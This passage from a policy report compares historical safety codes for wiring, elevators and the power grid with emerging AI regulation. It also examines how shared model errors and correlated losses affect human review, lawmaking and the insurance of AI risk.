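Users' update habits made a large difference. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. It advises companies to wait a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes. Waiting would have protected them from this shared defect.

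In October, attackers released another malicious version of LiteLLM's software, using a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and never canceled (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of that version. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

### Can companies make their products fail differently?

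A company can't easily change how a supplier trained its model, but it can fine-tune the model, write its own instructions or have people check the results. The evidence for fine-tuning comes mainly from the 2022 experiments, where it reduced the overlap in failures compared with probing. Those experiments used much smaller models than today's, so companies have reason to measure the effect rather than assume it.

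Changing the instructions looks less promising. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on computer code in which neither new instructions nor a higher randomness setting restored variety to a single model's output. In the comparison of AI judges, language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions warned about the over-literal reading that might have caused them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes another experiment, in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, while human players in the same games learned to differ.

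Products built on the same model may differ more if companies leave fewer decisions to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied programmers on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. The programmers' overall strategies stayed varied, but the details they left to AI converged on the same defaults. A bank that decides for itself which facts matter in a loan application may therefore differ more from its competitors than one that asks a model to assess the whole file. According to the paper, the kinds of decisions people leave to AI will probably change, and if people hand over strategy as well, their strategies may also converge.

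A market's response can also break up agreement between AI models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* tested models in a freight market where prices, capacity and ratings responded to the models' choices. The models agreed almost completely on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part. Lending may do less to break up agreement, because being rejected by one bank doesn't make a borrower more attractive to the next.

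Human review works only if people make different mistakes from the model. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 messages wrong, and a nurse who answered the same messages alone would also get 10 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the nurse should miss about one of the model's errors. If half of the nurse's mistakes are on the same messages as the model's, the nurse will miss five. The real number could be higher, since a nurse who reads the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

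People's mistakes overlap too. Toups and colleagues examined the results of three AI models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the doctors' results were even more alike than the models'. But the models were especially likely to be right or wrong together on darker skin, while the doctors showed no such difference. So a second AI opinion might be least useful to patients with darker skin. The study compared doctors with doctors and models with models, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would repeat a model's mistake.

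A company can check for shared mistakes itself. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of examples with known correct answers, then using it to find the mistakes that several judges share. A hospital could do the same with old patient messages, testing its nurses as well as its models.

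## Do separate rules grow into common ones, and how long does it take?

A common rule can require every hospital to test its AI software for mistakes that other products share, while a single hospital can only test its own. The rules for electricity and elevators began as separate lists by insurers, cities and manufacturers. Combining them took 16 years for wiring and about 60 for elevators. The common rules then became law only where a state or city adopted them.

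### How the wiring codes multiplied

The seven rules that New York's fire insurers adopted in 1881 covered only New York, and other insurers and the power companies wrote their own. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) counts five incompatible American codes by 1896, but that number may come from a misunderstanding. According to the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, which met in New York that March, a pamphlet printed five codes for comparison, and two of them were British. The three American codes came from the power companies' association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, and the Factory Mutuals, a group that insured about $700 million of property.

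Insurers and electrical companies had tried to agree on common rules before. In August 1890, representatives of 14 insurance organizations met the leading electrical manufacturers at Cape May, New Jersey, and set up a joint bureau. Its committee finished a code within about a year, and insurers across the country generally accepted it. But the bureau's president never called another meeting, and the insurers went on amending the rules without the electrical companies. This account comes from William Brophy, who spoke for the power companies, though an insurance delegate who had been at Cape May confirmed it.

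The power companies had a practical reason to try again. Their association's president complained that members often had to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. The president didn't expect any rule to last 20 years, and wanted a permanent committee that could change the rules from time to time.

### Who came to the conference of 1896

The 22 people listed in the minutes came from associations of electrical engineers, architects, fire chiefs, street railways, power companies and insurers, and from General Electric, Westinghouse, the Bell telephone company and two telegraph companies. One of the telegraph companies was Western Union, whose lineman John Feeks had died on a New York wire in 1889. Nobody on the list represented the electricians and linemen who handled the wires.

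The architect Alfred Stone noticed that Westinghouse had sent a delegate and Western Electric, another manufacturer, had not. He asked whether companies that sold electrical equipment should help write the rules. The conference adopted a compromise worked out by a committee that included Stone and a General Electric manager. Manufacturers could attend and speak but not vote on the rules. The drafting went to seven men, three of them from insurance organizations.

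### What the delegates disagreed about

One dispute concerned how much current a wire could safely carry. A thick wire stays cooler than a thin one but needs more copper, so caution costs money. The table compares the limits for No. 0000 wire, which is nearly half an inch thick:

| Rules | Temperature rise at full load | Current limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies and Factory Mutuals | 18°F | 175 amps |
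| National Board of Fire Underwriters | 25°F | 218 amps |
| National Electrical Code, 1897, rubber-covered wire | Not stated | 210 amps |
| National Electrical Code, 1897, weatherproof wire | Not stated | 312 amps |

The engineer Arthur Kennelly, whose measurements were the basis for the lowest limits, considered a wire safe if a person could keep a hand closed around it. That is possible up to about 122°F, so on an 86°F summer day the wire could warm by 36°F, twice what the strictest codes allowed. Because heating rises with the square of the current, doubling the temperature rise allows about 41 percent more current. Kennelly estimated the extra current at roughly 50 percent.

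Stone, an architect, asked whether heat too mild to start a fire might still damage the insulation. Kennelly wasn't aware of any such danger. But the National Board of Fire Underwriters' 1897 *National Electrical Code* set a lower current limit for rubber-covered wires because heat gradually spoiled the rubber.

The delegates also argued about bus bars, the heavy metal bars that distribute current behind a switchboard. Several wanted to cover them, and Brophy, whose department was legally responsible for Boston's wires, said the city couldn't permit bare high-voltage bars that might kill someone. William Merrill, an insurance delegate, replied that 80 percent of the country's plants had bare bars and that making them change would be hard. The code of 1897 followed common practice and allowed bare bars.

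Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that expensive standards would "stagnate the whole business," as Jones believed they had in London. Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's electrical bureau, worried more about enforcement and didn't want rules that relied on "Please, will you." Brophy had found that legitimate contractors in Boston cooperated, while others did bad work cheaply and hid it from the inspectors. A code without legal force could therefore put careful contractors at a disadvantage.

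### A national code that left room for local judgment

According to Earley, the drafting committee sent its proposal to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. Delegates from nine associations voted unanimously to recommend the resulting code. It required telegraph and telephone wires to hang on separate crossarms from lighting and power wires, which guarded against the kind of contact that had probably killed Feeks eight years earlier.

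The code was a consensus standard, so it bound nobody until an insurer or a government required it. Local inspectors also had a lot of discretion. For example, they could permit a generator that didn't meet the insulation rule and decide what kind of case a motor needed. As a result, two cities that adopted the same text could enforce somewhat different rules.

### Why danger to people needed a second code

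The National Electrical Code was mainly a fire code, and a precaution against fire can make a machine more dangerous to touch. The delegates of 1896 had faced this problem with generators. If a generator's insulation fails, its metal frame can become live and shock an attendant standing on the floor. Connecting the frame to the ground protects the attendant, but a second fault, perhaps in a shop the generator supplies, could then complete a circuit through the earth and start a fire.

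The 1897 code required owners to insulate machine frames from the ground where practicable. By 1915 the Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that later surveyed elevator interlocks, expected owners to ground most machine frames, including many already in use.

That advice appears in the Bureau of Standards' *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915). The Bureau had found that few companies had printed instructions for working safely with electricity, and that no generally accepted construction rules focused on danger to life. It offered to add such rules to the fire code, but participants at a November 1914 conference generally preferred two separate codes. Separate codes were easier to write, though the Bureau admitted that inspectors might disagree about whether they were easier to administer.

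Representatives of electrical workers helped prepare the draft, which had 293 rules. Some rules used "shall" and were mandatory, while others used "should" because they suited some companies better than others. The Bureau proposed a trial year in which companies would try to comply and report problems before anyone enforced the code strictly. It warned that without a single code, states and cities would write different ones and face "years of confusion" before somebody combined them, as had happened with fire rules.

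### How engineers took over the elevator code

Massachusetts required protection around factory elevators in 1877. *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), dates the first big-city rules to between 1911 and 1914, in San Francisco, Boston and New York. The city rules drew mainly on practical experience, anecdotes and accident reports, and they weren't consistent with one another.

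The manufacturers wrote the first national code in 1917. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1* explains how the engineers replaced it in 1921. Their code came from a committee on protecting industrial workers. A department manager at General Electric chaired the committee, and none of its members worked in the elevator industry. Another 55 people helped, 24 of them from elevator companies and related firms, so the industry supplied about 37 percent of everyone involved.

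For the 1925 edition, the elevator industry had nine of 37 committee seats, or 24 percent. Those nine members came from six companies, compared with 15 in 1921. A smaller committee may have found it easier to agree, but it gave fewer manufacturers a direct say. The same nine served again for the 1931 edition.

In New York, a local rule kept elevators slow after the reason for it had gone. The city's 1911 building code limited them to 700 feet a minute, because that was about as fast as a human operator could safely control a car. By the late 1920s automatic controls could handle higher speeds, and the architects of the Empire State Building wanted up to 1,200 feet a minute, which would cut a 1,000-foot climb at full speed from 86 seconds to 50. The city couldn't revise its code before the building opened in May 1931, so Otis installed fast elevators, ran them at the old limit, and planned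 to adjust their controls once the law changed.

Rules could also differ by type of building. Elevator World's *Early 20th-Century European Elevator Regulations, Part One* describes a 1901 British law that required factories to fence their hoists. In 1904 an official report recommended 13 further precautions, including safety brakes on every car. The chief inspector of factories hoped that owners would adopt them voluntarily, and by 1910 none had become law. Factory workers nevertheless had slightly more legal protection than people who rode passenger elevators in hotels or offices, because Britain still had no national safety rules for those elevators.

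### When a national code becomes law in Ohio

A state that adopts a consensus code usually adopts one particular edition. When the engineers publish another, the state has to decide again. The Ohio Bureau of Operations & Maintenance's *Elevator Code Adoption Dates* (2024) makes it possible to measure the delay:

| Edition or supplement | In force in Ohio from | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | April 1974 | 1 year |
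| 1990 | January 1992 | 2 years |
| 2000 | April 2002 | 2 years |
| 2010 | March 2012 | 2 years |
| 2016 | January 2018 | 2 years |
| 2019 | July 2024 | 5 years |

Before 1974, Ohio used its own state code, the "Red Book." New York City began adopting editions of the national code soon after 1938. By the time Ohio moved to the 2019 edition, the engineers had already published a newer one.

A state may reasonably delay adopting a new rule to see how it works elsewhere. But a person who rides elevators in several states may depend on several editions of the same code without knowing it.

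### From a voluntary grid council to federal law

The electrical codes covered wires and equipment, not how utilities should run a shared grid. After the blackout of 1965, Congress considered giving a federal agency power over reliability. In 1968 the utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council, which wrote standards but couldn't fine anyone for ignoring them.

Voluntary standards are especially weak on a grid because a utility that saves money on tree trimming keeps all the savings, while its neighbors share the cost if a line fails. By the late 1990s the council itself was asking for binding rules, but Congress hadn't passed them when the August 2003 blackout began on FirstEnergy's lines in Ohio. Investigators found that the company had violated several of the voluntary standards.

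Under a law Congress passed in 2005, an industry organization drafts the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decides whether to approve them. The commission chose the old council's successor to draft them and approved 83 standards in March 2007. They became binding that June, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Binding standards haven't ended large blackouts. In 2011 a failure that began in Arizona cut power to about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest and Mexico.

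### How many years it took

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the first serious harm. The table uses early, well-documented harms that appear earlier in this history:

| Technology | Start | Common rules | Years | Why this start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 1881 | National Electrical Code, 1897 | 16 | An insurer had reportedly counted 23 mill fires by then |
| Elevators | 1861 | Engineers' code, 1921 | 60 | A worker died when an Otis elevator fell in New York |
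| Power grid | 1965 | Binding federal standards, 2007 | 42 | The first of the three large blackouts |

Other reasonable choices of start and end dates give very different numbers. The utilities had voluntary standards within a few years of the 1965 blackout, and the binding ones came less than four years after the 2003 blackout. For elevators, counting from the city rules of 1911 gives ten years instead of 60. The end dates also aren't equivalent, because the grid standards were federal law and the other two codes weren't.

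The difference between wiring and elevators is probably due partly to who paid for accidents. A fire insurer with customers in many cities lost money whenever bad wiring burned down a mill it insured, so it had a reason to want the same precautions everywhere. Elevator accidents usually killed one person at a time, and for decades the owner often paid little or nothing. States began passing workers' compensation laws around 1911, which made employers and their insurers pay for more accidents. The national elevator codes followed within about ten years, though the timing doesn't prove that the laws led to the codes.

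These cases can't show how long common rules for AI will take to develop. The European Union's first duties for general-purpose models took effect less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, much faster than any of the rules in the table. The United States had no comparable national law in December 2026. AI's first serious harm also has no obvious date, because people disagree about which harms to count and how far AI caused them.

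### What accidents make possible

A dramatic accident can make it possible to pass a rule that had no chance a month earlier. Some companies and campaigners use this opportunity for their own purposes. Edison cited the deaths on New York's wires when he called for a ban on a rival's alternating current. The voluntary council that utilities formed in 1968 was a real response to a blackout, but it also helped them avoid federal control for decades.

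The same thing is happening with AI. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the leaders of the Senate, citing that summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for binding safety standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). The incidents may well justify such rules. But many of these groups had wanted regulation before the incidents, just as many AI companies had opposed it, so it is worth asking whether each proposal would have prevented the accidents its supporters cite. A rule that targets only the company or product in the news could leave the cause in place everywhere else.

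This pattern is based on a few episodes, and elevators don't fit it well. Elevator accidents killed hundreds of people over several decades before the country had a national code. People died one or two at a time, and perhaps no single accident was shocking enough to force a decision. Harm from AI could also build up this way, for example through thousands of unfair rejections of job applicants.

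### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act sets separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models and companies that build or use products for risky purposes. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. They must also explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

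Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

A company that adapts someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties, but only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold: the adaptation uses about one third of the computing power used for the original training. A hospital software company that fine-tunes a large model would normally use far less.

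Other parts of the act cover risky uses such as hiring and lending. The company that makes a hiring program has to manage the program's risks, and the employer has to follow the instructions and have competent people supervise it. These duties were to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The proposal wouldn't postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers.

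### California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours. The difference is inconvenient, but a developer can comply with both laws by meeting the shorter deadline.

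CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state and international rules that developers should adopt and publish safety plans. This consensus resembles that of 1896, when the wiring codes agreed on many precautions but set different limits.

Colorado is mainly concerned with how companies use AI. Its legislature passed a broad law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a move away from regulating the technology and toward regulating its results. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, explains how the new law divides the work:

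- The developer must tell customers what its software is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data it learned from.
- The deployer, such as an employer or bank, must notify people before using the software for an important decision about them.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language and how to request a human review.

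If the software leads to illegal discrimination, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended. People can't sue under the act itself, so the state's attorney general enforces it.

The Colorado law and California's rules for automated decisions both start on January 1, 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that their thresholds are very different. California's rules apply only to businesses that its privacy law already covers. An applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation from an employer in Denver but not from a small firm in San Diego that used the same program.

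The details in Colorado were still changing in the fall. The attorney general's office promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise wouldn't bind future decisions, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and compliance. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for compliance, but its complaint about timing has some merit, because the final rules weren't due until shortly before the law took effect. By contrast, the Bureau of Standards offered electrical companies a full trial year in 1915.

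### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for advanced AI by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

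- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

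The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these, but most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would apply from July 2028. A White House task force has moved faster, giving developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a change from earlier in the year. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of regulations (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought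 it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

The table shows where the main duties fall:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Developer of the model or software | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Documentation; testing and incident reports for the most powerful models | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety plan, incident reports | None |
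| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Safety plan, incident reports | None |
| California automated-decision rules | Start January 1, 2027 | Few | Notice, explanations and, in some cases, a way to opt out |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Information for customers | Notice, explanations, human review |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Not law | Evaluations, possible blocking of models | Not the main target |

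American law is therefore developing along two lines, with rules for developers that deal mostly with catastrophic risks and rules for deployers that deal mostly with unfair decisions about individuals. Both could miss an ordinary defect that many deployers share. If a model misreads doctors' abbreviations, the mistake may be too small for a developer's catastrophe plan, and a hospital that uses the model to summarize notes may not be making the kind of decision that Colorado's law covers. Health regulators and malpractice law could still apply, but other hospitals would not necessarily learn of the defect through either.

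### Is a patchwork a useful experiment?

Defenders of a regulatory patchwork argue that states can try different rules and copy the ones that work. The history of elevators partly supports this. Philadelphia required interlocks before the country had a national code, and its record gave the Bureau of Standards' engineers evidence that the devices could work for years. If every state had followed New York City, which didn't require them, the engineers would have had much less to study.

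But the comparison existed only because somebody inspected thousands of landings in several places. Meanwhile, New Yorkers used elevators that mostly had no safety device at the landings, and they bore the risk of the experiment without having agreed to it.

Colorado replaced its first AI law, passed in 2024, before it took effect. Legislators learned what companies objected to, but not whether the law would have reduced discrimination or what compliance would have cost. A state that wants to know whether Colorado's new law works will need records of how many people ask for a human review and how often the review changes the decision.

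Separate rules also work better when the harm stays in the place that chose the rule. Philadelphia's elevator passengers were safer whatever New York did. Portugal, however, lost power in April 2025 even though it kept a stricter voltage limit than Spain. Rules for AI deployers are closer to the elevator case. If Colorado requires human review of loan decisions, its residents can benefit even if Utah does nothing.

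Rules for developers are more like those for the grid. A company will probably not train a separate model for each state, so one large state's demands can improve a product that people use everywhere. California's rules may protect people in Ohio this way. A dangerous model from a place with weak rules can also cause harm far away. These spillovers make a stronger case for common rules on developers than on deployers.

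A national law doesn't guarantee common rules, though. When Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, it required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe". Federal judges appointed the inspectors locally, and standards varied by region. Congress added detailed requirements in 1852 and a central inspection service in 1871. An AI law that required "adequate" testing but left each inspector to interpret the term could have the same problem.

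A national minimum that states may exceed would reduce the gaps and still allow experiments. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants this arrangement. It would have suited elevators well, because a federal requirement for interlocks wouldn't have stopped Philadelphia from testing better ones. It suits AI developers less well if states impose conflicting requirements, such as one state ordering a developer to keep records that another orders it to delete. Congress could resolve such conflicts individually without cancelling every state AI law.

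## Can insurers enforce safety when losses may arrive together?

Fire insurers could make factory owners who needed coverage follow a wiring code, even if it had no legal force. Insurers paid when a building burned, so they had a reason to inspect its wiring, and they could refuse to cover an owner who ignored their advice. Some researchers hope insurers will enforce AI safety in the same way. But most electrical fires damaged one building at a time, while a flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of policyholders in the same week.

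### How fire insurers policed wiring

The rules of 1881 let New York's insurers check an installation before they covered it, and the national code of 1897 gave inspectors in different cities the same rules to work from. If an inspector reported bad wiring, the insurer could refuse cover until the owner repaired it, and few mill owners could afford to go without insurance.

Insurers could also charge less to cover buildings with approved wiring. If an owner saved $20 a year on premiums, an extra $100 spent on good wiring would pay for itself in five years. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) expresses hope that AI insurance will work this way, with companies adopting safer practices to get cheaper cover. But good evidence that fire insurers gave such discounts for wiring is hard to find. According to a Richmond Fed history of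 the period, premiums in 1904 were typically no lower for fire-resistant buildings. The threat of refusing cover may therefore have mattered more than the price.

### William Merrill and the Chicago fair

An inspector could see whether an electrician had installed a wire properly, but not whether a new kind of switch would overheat after a year. William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, wanted the insurers to test electrical products before they went on sale. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), they turned him down.

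The builders of the 1893 Chicago World's Fair had run miles of wiring through halls with flammable fronts of plaster and jute. Chicago's insurers remembered the fire that had destroyed much of the city in 1871 and considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought in Merrill, who checked the wiring and fire alarms and followed the fire patrols around the site. The insurers then issued their policies, at least partly because of his inspections.

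Manufacturers whom Merrill had met at the fair asked him how they could confirm that their products were safe. In 1894 he founded a testing bureau in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with backing from fire insurers and some of the manufacturers. It started with $350 of equipment, according to Brady's *129 Years*. Its first report, on March 24, concerned an asbestos paper sold as fireproof insulation. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but couldn't be considered an electrical insulator. In 1895 his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters began to contribute.

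Nearly all of this comes from UL. *Engineering Progress* is an authorized history, and it praises the UL label for its "incorruptible credibility." UL's accounts also differ in emphasis. *Our History* says the fair ran without a major electrical fire, while *Engineering Progress* says electrical fires continued but were few. Neither gives the insurers' losses, which would be better evidence of what Merrill's inspections achieved.

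### What the UL label did for buyers

UL began putting labels on approved products in 1906. A shopkeeper who couldn't judge the inside of a switch could look for the label, and so could an insurance inspector. To earn the label, a manufacturer submitted samples, and UL's engineers tested them under harsh conditions until the samples failed. A council of outside experts reviewed the findings. UL's inspectors then visited the factory regularly, because a company might submit a good sample and sell something worse.

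In 1916 a test by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) took a month on average, and about half of the products passed. Manufacturers paid for the test whether or not their product passed. UL issued about 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

The label covered the product but not its installation. Under a 1914 agreement, UL decided whether devices were suitable, the National Board and the National Fire Protection Association handled the other work, and all three cooperated on installation rules. This division was sensible because one laboratory could find a shared defect, such as a badly designed switch, on behalf of every buyer, while only someone in the building could find a loose connection.

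The National Board worried that UL's findings would draw it into lawsuits, and Merrill wanted UL to be independent of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. So in 1917 UL separated its finances from the Board's and relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. The 1916 failure rate suggests that UL wasn't simply selling approvals, though a manufacturer could often make minor changes and pay for another test.

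### Why separate losses are easier to insure

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of a $1 million loss. The insurer should expect to pay 100 claims, or $100 million, in an average year. That average is the same whether the losses are separate or have a common cause. What changes is the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's losses typically fall from the average:

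Separate losses: $1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

One cause strikes everyone: $1 million × 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $995 million

Now suppose that only a tenth of each policy's risk is common to all. Each policy has a 0.9 percent chance of a loss of its own, and there is a 0.1 percent chance of an event that costs every policyholder $1 million at once. The standard deviation is then about $316 million:

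| Share of the risk that is common to all | Average yearly losses | Standard deviation | Losses in an ordinary year | Losses when the common cause strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $10 million | About $100 million | Does not apply |
| A tenth | $100 million | $316 million | About $90 million | About $10.1 billion |
| All | $100 million | $995 million | None | $10 billion |

If the losses are separate, $135 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If a tenth of the risk comes from a common cause, the insurer needs about $10 billion to pay the claims in the remaining year. The insurer may not see this risk in its records, because it has a 97 percent chance of going 30 years without a loss from the common cause. Its losses in those years would average $90 million, so the business would look slightly better than it was.

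Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem of losses that arrive together. If losses are independent, going from 10,000 policies to 40,000 cuts the standard deviation of total losses from 10 percent of the average to 5 percent. If a tenth of the risk comes from an event that hits every policy at once, the standard deviation stays at 316 percent of the average.

Electrical products had shared defects too, but these seldom produced all their claims on one day. Suppose 1,000 of the insured buildings had a bad switch that doubled their yearly risk of a claim from 1 to 2 percent. The insurer would pay about ten extra claims a year, and its inspectors might notice the pattern while most of the switches were still working. Some flaws in AI models could emerge as gradually, but others could arrive in an update that reaches every customer overnight. Tests have shown that AI models share many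 mistakes, but not how often the resulting losses would arrive together.

### When whole cities burned

Fire insurers knew about correlated losses, because one fire could destroy a whole business district. In February 1904 a fire in Baltimore burned for 31 hours, destroyed more than 1,500 buildings and did about $100 million of damage. Two years later an earthquake and fire destroyed more than 28,000 buildings in San Francisco. IRMI, which publishes reference works on insurance, puts the insured losses at $180 million to $235 million. To pay claims, 37 insurers had to demand a total of $32 million from their stockholders.

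Insurers had usually paid for such disasters by raising premiums afterward. The Richmond Fed explains that after the Baltimore fire, their leaders realized that political pressure and competition were making this harder. The National Board sent engineers to examine cities' water supplies and fire departments, and in 1905 it published a model building code. That year its engineers also warned that San Francisco was likely to burn. The city burned a few months later, too soon for it to have been rebuilt in response to the warning.

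An insurer could also limit how many policies it had in one place. Suppose the 10,000 policies are spread equally over ten cities, each with a 0.1 percent chance of burning down in any year. If the cities burn independently, the standard deviation of annual losses falls from $316 million to about $100 million. Insurers used detailed street maps to see how much they had covered on each block.

An insurer of AI users would need a similar map of which model each customer's software relies on, but many customers don't know. Spreading policies across ten AI models would reduce the insurer's risk less than spreading them across ten cities if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

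### How insurers are excluding AI

For several years, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI simply because nothing in them excluded it. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI," according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. This is the policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three forms:

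| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a business's products or completed work |

ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses." Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. A court may have to decide whether the camera's approval counts as a "response."

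The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, such as those covering professional errors. CSIS reports that it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose its cover because someone suing it alleged that it had used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. More than 60 insurers have asked for exclusions. Approval permits an exclusion, but an insurer might not use it. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims from generative AI would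 probably increase. CSIS says the company has no current plans to use its exclusion. Nobody will know how common the exclusions are until more businesses renew their policies. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back for fear of losing customers.

The growth in AI lawsuits helps explain the insurers' caution. The number filed in the United States rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. Most were about issues such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies had told their shareholders. The lawsuits are good evidence that legal costs are rising, but they don't show that one faulty model has yet caused thousands of claims at once.

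The share of businesses using AI kept rising during 2026, even though the first insurance exclusions for AI had taken effect in January. CSIS's argument that an activity is effectively prohibited for many American businesses, perhaps most, if they can't insure it therefore looks too strong so far. The exclusions could still have more effect as more policies come up for renewal, especially on suppliers whose customers demand proof of insurance.

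### Why AI does badly on the insurers' own test

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. They include whether losses happen at random, how large they can be, whether customers can afford the premiums and whether the law allows the cover. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. It found that AI failed three of them, did poorly on five and passed one. The Geneva Association's summary names the three failures as the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the difference between what customers and insurers know. (One passage in the CSIS study wrongly lists the frequency of losses instead of their average size.)

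An insurer's maximum possible loss depends on how many of its customers have losses together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon distinguishes between a large loss at one company and a mistake by an AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once. Insurers can plan for the first by limiting what they pay any one customer. They can't afford the second, because they may have to pay up to that limit on every policy in the same week.

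To show how hard it is to estimate an average loss, CSIS cites cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. It attributes them all to AI systems that confidently produce false content, but Anthropic's settlement was over copyright, and another case was a $25 million theft by criminals who used a fake video. An insurer would normally price such different risks separately, so the range makes AI losses look less predictable than they may be for a single well-defined use.

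The third and most practical failure is that an insurer can't easily see which models a customer uses or whether employees check the results. Customers may become careless once they have cover (moral hazard), and those who most want cover may also be the most likely to need it (adverse selection). The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and found signs of adverse selection, since firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance.

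The association calls its own ratings subjective. Its survey also shows confusion in the market, with more than 60 percent of medium-sized and large firms believing their existing policies already covered generative AI.

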